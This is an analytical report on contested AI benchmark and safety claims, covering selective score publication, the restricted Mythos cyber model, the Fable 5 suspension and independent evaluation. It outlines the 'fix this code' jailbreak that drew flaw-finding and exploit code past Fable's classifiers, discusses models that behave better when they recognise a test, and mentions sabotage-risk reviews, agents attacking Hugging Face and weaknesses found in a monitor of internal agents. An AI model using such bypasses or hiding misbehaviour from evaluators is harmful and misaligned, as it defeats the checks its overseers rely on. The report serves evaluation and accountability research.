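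Critics alleged that Meta had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4 and given the public a different one. The dispute centred on Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models that Meta released. According to Forlini, Meta denied artificially boosting the scores. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026).

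If one version of a model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 78, their averages are 70 and 71.5. A developer that publishes the 80 and the 78 under one name appears to have a model that averages 79, though neither version does. LeCun held a senior post, so his account deserves more weight than a competitor's suspicion, but it is still one man's recollection. A record of which version produced each score would show whether he is right. If he is, and the people who published the scores knew it, they were bluffing rather than disagreeing about method.

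### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't subtract the effect of selecting the best one. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants there could be before that effect would cancel out a published lead.

They begin by assuming that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the competing model. Under that assumption a misleading lead is most likely when all k variants are exactly as good as the competitor. The chance that the best of them nevertheless shows a lead greater than m is

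P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ].

Here G is the luck that all the variants share, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. For a given G, each variant stays below the lead m with probability Φ(…), so the kth power is the chance that all k of them do. E averages this over the possible values of G. If the formula's result is no more than 5 per cent, the lead counts as evidence that the developer has at least one better model. The largest k that keeps the result within 5 per cent is the most hidden variants there could be with the lead still counting as evidence.

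A model tested alone needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors. With 27 independent variants, the required lead would be about 2.9 standard errors. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, so the required lead is roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to count as evidence that it was better, even if the developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem on that leaderboard, because most differences between neighbouring ranks are indistinguishable from noise even without it. Of the few larger leads, one no longer counts as evidence if the developer tried three or more versions.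 Another, of 3.01 standard errors on a later edition, still counted as evidence after every adjustment that Yang and Chen reported.

The method's weak point is that only the developer knows how alike its variants are. For one family of models, Yang and Chen estimated a correlation of 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the tests. The method also doesn't cover developers that study their benchmark results and build the next variant to score higher, as many surely do. A lead that fails the calculation may still be real, because failing means only that the published score is insufficient evidence for it.

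### o3 and the Mathematical Olympiad

Two older disputes were about which version of the model was tested and who marked the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which, according to Fortune (2025), scored just over 25 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent.

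Epoch offered several innocent explanations, quoted in gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, added that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every version on sale was smaller than the one tested before release. Computing power had affected scores on ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

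OpenAI's figure could therefore have been accurate for the model it demonstrated but a poor guide to the one it sold. People were suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and, according to Fortune, had apparently told Epoch to keep this quiet until the day it unveiled o3. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check whether it had.

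In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each claimed 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators had marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had hired three former medallists to mark its own. A DeepMind researcher objected that nobody could claim a medal unless their answers were marked under the official guidelines, and that losing one point would mean silver.

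The objection was fair about the medal. It mattered less for the mathematics, because OpenAI published its proofs and others could grade them again. However, the finished proofs didn't show how many attempts had failed.

### What a rerun needs

A score that others can repeat has to come with enough detail to rebuild the test.

| What the developer should publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
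| The exact version of the model and its level of effort | Customers get a weaker model than the one tested, as with o3 |
| The harness code, the prompt and the interface settings | The harness passes for the model, as on ARC-AGI-3 |
| The spending limit and the actual cost | A bigger budget looks like a better model |
| The questions used and any left out | Testers compare 180 problems with 290 |
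| The number of attempts and how they make up the score | One success in four looks like reliability |
| The marking code, the judge model or the graders' instructions | A point more or less decides the medal |
| The number of variants and settings tried | The best of 27 looks like a typical result |
| Known overlap with training data, and who had access to the questions | Memory looks like skill |

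ARC Prize comes close to this standard for its own tests. It publishes its code, the settings for each model and a replay of every game, and OpenAI's challenge in July depended on such material. Epoch publishes the definitions of its tasks. OpenAI's system card for Astra doesn't even give the number of questions in its hallucination test, according to Reuel and Hardy.

Outsiders still can't repeat a score on the semi-private games because ARC Prize has to keep those games secret. They can rerun the public games or take ARC Prize's word, unless it adopts something like cryptographic commitments, which let the owner of a secret test prove it hasn't changed the questions.

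The other obstacle is the cost of repeating tests. When ARC Prize changed its standard prompt, it decided not to retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Repeating all twelve Astra runs would cost roughly $360,000 at the prices in the foundation's table.

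## Disputes over restricted models, dangers and safeguards

When a developer won't sell access to a model, outsiders can't pay to rerun its tests on that model. A rival that doubts a claim about the model has six possible responses.

| Response | Cost to the rival | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the claim in public | Almost nothing | Nothing by itself |
| Replicate part of it with other models | Staff time and computing power | Whether other models share the ability, but not whether the restricted model has it |
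| Release a comparable model | A great deal, unless the rival had planned the model anyway | That the ability exists elsewhere, if outsiders can test the new model |
| Seek access | Negotiation, and usually something in return | More than the other responses, within the developer's terms |
| Alert a government | A report and a phone call | Whatever the government then checks and makes public |
| Say nothing | Nothing | Nothing, and customers may take silence for agreement |

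Rivals and other outsiders tried most of these in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release.

### The claims about Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, presents Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model. Anthropic was worried mainly about the model's skill at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The flaws it had found included a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Anthropic gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the partners, so the programme included companies that develop their own models.

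Restricting Mythos made sense only if two things were true: the model had dangerous abilities, and attackers couldn't easily get the same abilities elsewhere.

Later that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing without addressing either point. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to somebody who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. His criticism was of Anthropic's motives for warning people, and the warnings could all be accurate even if he was right about the motives.

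Sceptics had a stronger argument once OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. If the two models are equally able, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than it seemed to. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that either model is harmless, because attackers need time to adopt new tools, safeguards may stop some of them, and victims often don't know what an attacker used.

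In June, OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI did so at the US government's request and that Altman called the process less than optimal. The restriction therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had come to share Anthropic's view.

### Looking for the same flaws with smaller models

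Security companies without access to Mythos could test whether other models would find the flaws Anthropic had made public. AISLE, which has run its own AI bug-hunting system since 2025, gave the relevant code to eight models. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including a small one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

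Commenters in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that AISLE had isolated the relevant code first, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. One of them also counted false alarms and found that the models had flagged 12 of 18 sound samples as well as all 18 flawed ones. In a hypothetical program with 1,000 sections and one serious flaw, a model with those rates would flag the flawed section and about 666 sound ones, and somebody would have to check them all.

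AISLE answered with a second experiment, *System Over Model*, in which small models searched whole codebases without being pointed to the right place. They detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. They also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, which is stronger evidence because nobody knew the answers beforehand. AISLE released its tool, and clearbluejar ran it with two freely available models on about 50 files in *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a rerun cast doubt on that. A result that changes between runs suggests that small models can find such flaws, but not reliably.

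Vidoc Security's main reservation in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* was also reliability. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that had already been fixed, and concluded that anyone could access the basic abilities but that turning them into a dependable operation remained hard. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* notes that neither replication casts doubt on how well Mythos performs overall. Both are evidence against the claim that only Mythos can do this work, and that evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

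### The UK institute's tests

Testing what Mythos could do required access to the model, which the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, received early. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had to judge whether the model was a real advance, not what Anthropic's motives were. The institute had run the same cybersecurity tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

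The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers short exercises in single skills and longer simulated attacks. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos did about as well as other leading models on the easier exercises.

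The main simulation is a company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The three complete attacks prove that Mythos can carry out the simulation, but they are weaker evidence of how far ahead it was. If two equally good models had three successes in 20 attempts between them, all three would be by Mythos about one time in ten by chance. The average number of steps measures the gap better because it also includes the failed attempts.

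The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation of industrial equipment, called Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones. The institute also expected Mythos to do better with a larger computing budget.

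In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but the increase could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before.

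The newer version also outperformed GPT-5.5, but the two models were close enough to partly support the sceptics. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had estimated in February that AI's cybersecurity abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend. Anthropic was right that Mythos was a large advance, but by mid-May another company had made one too.

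### The suspension of Fable 5

The next dispute was about safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5, built on the same underlying model, to the public. Fable's extra safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to help with a cyberattack. Both models were offline three days later.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June about a way its researchers had found around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion.

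Amazon would not discuss the details of its report, and the fullest accounts come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises Moussouris's account, in which the researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

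Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

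The government's conclusions are harder to establish. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the same letter, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it, which fits Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specifics.

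David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards) and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with the company.

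In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He referred questions about that evaluation to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and said the order hadn't gone through an interagency review. Without the evaluation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials had any evidence beyond Amazon's report.

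Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak existed but disputed its importance. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It called Amazon's method narrow and argued that if governments recalled models for flaws like this one, almost nobody could release a new model. At the end of June it added that all eight other models it had tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could repeat them.

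Amazon's narrow jailbreak of Fable doesn't contradict what Anthropic had said from the start, that it couldn't make the model immune to jailbreaks. But Fable's classifiers were supposed to block Amazon's request, and they didn't. Anthropic says it designed them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon got into this margin but no further. That is plausible, because many weaker models could do the same work. However, Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and if it could put every new jailbreak inside the margin after the fact, no jailbreak would ever count against its safeguards.

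About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This supported Anthropic's case for restoring Fable but weakened its April case for restricting Mythos. Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model, and that Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the extra capability. That position is consistent, but it left Anthropic arguing that one product was exceptionally powerful while another built on the same model was ordinary.

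Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations to use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's concerns. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that this followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Fable became available again the next day.

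By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. If one attempt in 100 got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the suspension is hard to justify on technical grounds, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings.

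According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that he could reimpose the controls if it didn't. Because the technical fix and these commitments came together, outsiders can't tell which persuaded him to lift the controls.

Amazon's report alerting the government took few resources to produce, while Anthropic lost its best public model for more than two weeks. A competitor could exploit that difference with an exaggerated report, though there is no evidence that Amazon did. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government.

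To make such reports easier to judge, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would add little to existing tools and so score low on that measure. It would probably score high on ease of use and discovery, since it was simple and newspapers had described it. Its overall score would therefore depend on how the scale weights the four measures, which Anthropic had not yet specified.

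### When rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, a year before the Fable dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models, and they published their results simultaneously on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. Each company ran its internal tests on models the other had already released. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Anthropic Safety Evaluation Results* (2025), OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. An ordinary customer could have run many of the tests, but not with those safeguards relaxed.

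*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic used simulated situations to look for flattery of users, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested how well Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks and followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed.

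Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model in their joint tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* says that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models. The VentureBeat article counts o4-mini among the resistant models. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model can resist tricks and still agree to a harmful request made openly.

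Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its praise is more believable than criticism of a competitor would have been. But Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own tests, and a developer that has spent months fixing the faults its tests detect will tend to do well on them. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish, which may have kept them fair or made them lenient. An evaluator with no models of its own wouldn't face that conflict. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the weaknesses, so some findings already described an older generation of models.

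Most importantly, the hardest claims to check are about unreleased models, and neither company saw the other's. That was still the case after Microsoft ran OpenAI's perplexity test on its own model in 2026.

### Motives and truth

Sacks had made a similar charge to Altman's before the Fable dispute. He accused Anthropic of trying to frighten legislators about AI to get rules that suited it, a practice called regulatory capture. In Altman's version, the fear is aimed at customers.

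Anthropic had something to gain from both investors and the government. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public, so a reputation for having the most powerful model could help it attract more investment. It also wanted the government to write Anthropic's preferred approach to testing into regulation that would bind its competitors.

But the danger claims also hurt Anthropic's business. It gave up months of sales by holding Mythos back. Fable's filters blocked so many harmless requests that security professionals joked about them, and Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, a policy it said hurt it with customers. In June, an administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a similar threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's warnings may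 have contributed to that view. However, the suspension is poor evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because a cynical company might have given the same warnings without expecting the government to act on them.

Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable is just as ambiguous, because a company would have refused whether it sincerely believed the jailbreak was minor or talked about danger only when doing so was good for business.

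Knowing Anthropic's motives wouldn't settle whether Mythos was dangerous. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 50 per cent, and that a sincere developer would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A warning from that developer should raise the outsider's estimate to 90 per cent. A developer that uses fear as marketing would issue the warning either way, so the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

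An outsider who discovers that the warning was marketing should therefore go back to a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, not to zero. If an independent test then gives a result that is nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, the chance rises to 90 per cent, and the outsider does not have to rely on the developer's word. The institute's tests of Mythos were useful for this reason, although they covered only some of Anthropic's claims.

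The critics also had motives. Altman runs a competitor, and AISLE benefits if buyers believe a good system matters more than a powerful model. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That history is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the June order, but it doesn't show the order was wrong. AISLE's claim is the easiest to check because the company published its tool.

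## Independent evaluators and what they can confirm

Most of those who took sides over Mythos and Fable had a commercial stake in the debate or a dispute with Anthropic. An independent evaluator should have neither, but it usually sees only what the developer agrees to show it. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

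### From agreement to publication

On 5 November 2026, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was careful, but a reader could misunderstand each stage of it.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR set out to determine whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic's safeguards could cope with the faster pace, but a customer who hears that it spent eleven weeks examining the company may well assume that it checked them.

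METR had wide access, including to benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic supplied the data, and an evaluator can analyse records correctly without knowing which ones are missing. Evaluators have had much less access elsewhere. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data.

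Those investigators had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A short test can also miss a serious problem. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. If the testers had stopped earlier, they would have reported in good faith that the flaws were harmless.

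For its main measurement at Anthropic, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also cautioned that AI may have sped up only well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The interval doesn't account for either possibility.

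In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Overall progress could still be only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work of building a model 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of the old time, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. How much faster it can get depends on whether the slow half can be shortened. METR saw no significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi.

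A developer with the right to redact a report can remove information readers need to judge its conclusions, even if every conclusion stays in. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating whether the redactions removed anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. In November, however, METR had to tell readers that some of the findings behind its view of the risk were missing.

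News coverage introduced the last distortion by leaving out a qualification. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, but ETV Bharat and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* both opened with the unqualified claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The omission made this news more alarming, but a similar omission in coverage of a favourable finding would turn a narrow result into a general assurance.

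### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 chances to do something harmful, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent.

If an evaluator sees no failures in a set of trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials the bound is about 1 per cent, and a model that failed that often would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

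The trials also have to be independent and representative. If the evaluator used ten rewordings of each of 30 prompts, and the model treats all the rewordings of a prompt alike, the evaluator has in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and a clean run in such a test is poor evidence about an agent that can use tools. Attackers are never a random sample of users either, since they search for a request that works. An evaluation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Some testers lower a model's safeguards on purpose, and OpenAI (2026) points out that their results measure its underlying ability, not how it ordinarily behaves for the public.

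If a model can tell when it is being tested, the bound may mean very little. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. It then fails in only 0.5 per cent of trials, and the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. An evaluator who saw none would report a bound of 1 per cent, a fifth of the model's real failure rate. Several thousand more trials would almost certainly reveal the misbehaviour, but no number would if the model recognised every test. An evaluator would do better to examine records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which only the developer has.

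### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit gives and how much the auditors rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company provides | Yes. It matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers |
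| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, using more non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to rule out significant deception | Nothing that would let the company hide a material deception | Not yet |

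The level rates the audit rather than the developer, so a developer with a damning AAL-2 report may be no worse than one with a clean AAL-1 report, whose auditors had less chance of finding problems. A developer that advertises an "independent audit" without naming the level omits the information readers most need to interpret the result.

Higher levels take more time. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. A team that wanted to cover a whole company's security, governance and internal use of AI at that depth would need many more people or weeks. It would also have to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want its conclusions to expire automatically once the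 assumptions behind them no longer hold. They suggest deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, automated monitoring for things that change fast, and a new review after any major release or serious incident.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has reached varying verdicts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this assessment. It had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redacted passages mattered.

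METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Anthropic hadn't yet published the March version when the review came out, so METR (2026) could say only that it expected the public text to resemble the one it had read. Publishing both reviews was good practice because it shows readers how the draft changed. Otherwise, an evaluator that comments on drafts may be assessing its own suggestions without anyone noticing.

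In its next report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR responded in May that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It kept that verdict in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which was meant to account for changes that Anthropic had not yet made public. METR was judging Anthropic's argument and did not say that the model was dangerous.

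In autumn 2026, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's August report that the risk from automated research was low, but again questioned the report's method, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi. A reviewer can find an argument weak and still believe its conclusion for other reasons. But then the assurance depends on those reasons, and Anthropic's report and METR's agreement don't count as two separate confirmations.

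METR's low-risk verdict was also narrow. It covered only one of the three kinds of risk in the August report, leaving out misaligned models and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August report described the situation on 15 July. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, so by late October it had newer models than those METR had called low-risk. After reading METR's November study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Her view doesn't contradict the autumn review, because the models had changed and crossing that threshold is not a finding of high risk.

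### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for business, and it may have expertise in weapons and espionage that private evaluators lack. The UK institute's tests of Mythos were more informative than any that Anthropic's rivals could run from outside. But American and British government testers have mostly worked under voluntary agreements, so developers still decide whether to give them access.

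Governments have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and judged them weaker and less secure than leading American ones. Anybody who suspects bias can download DeepSeek's models and repeat those tests, but outsiders can't repeat the evaluation behind the Fable order.

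Taking part in a government test doesn't make an institute independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers joint exercises by ten national institutes and twelve African evaluation projects. Britain and Singapore led the testing in a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. In the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access were never more than partially independent.

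### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access and publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Altman promised the same kind of access that day, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have editorial independence. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models by sending questions through an interface and reading the answers.

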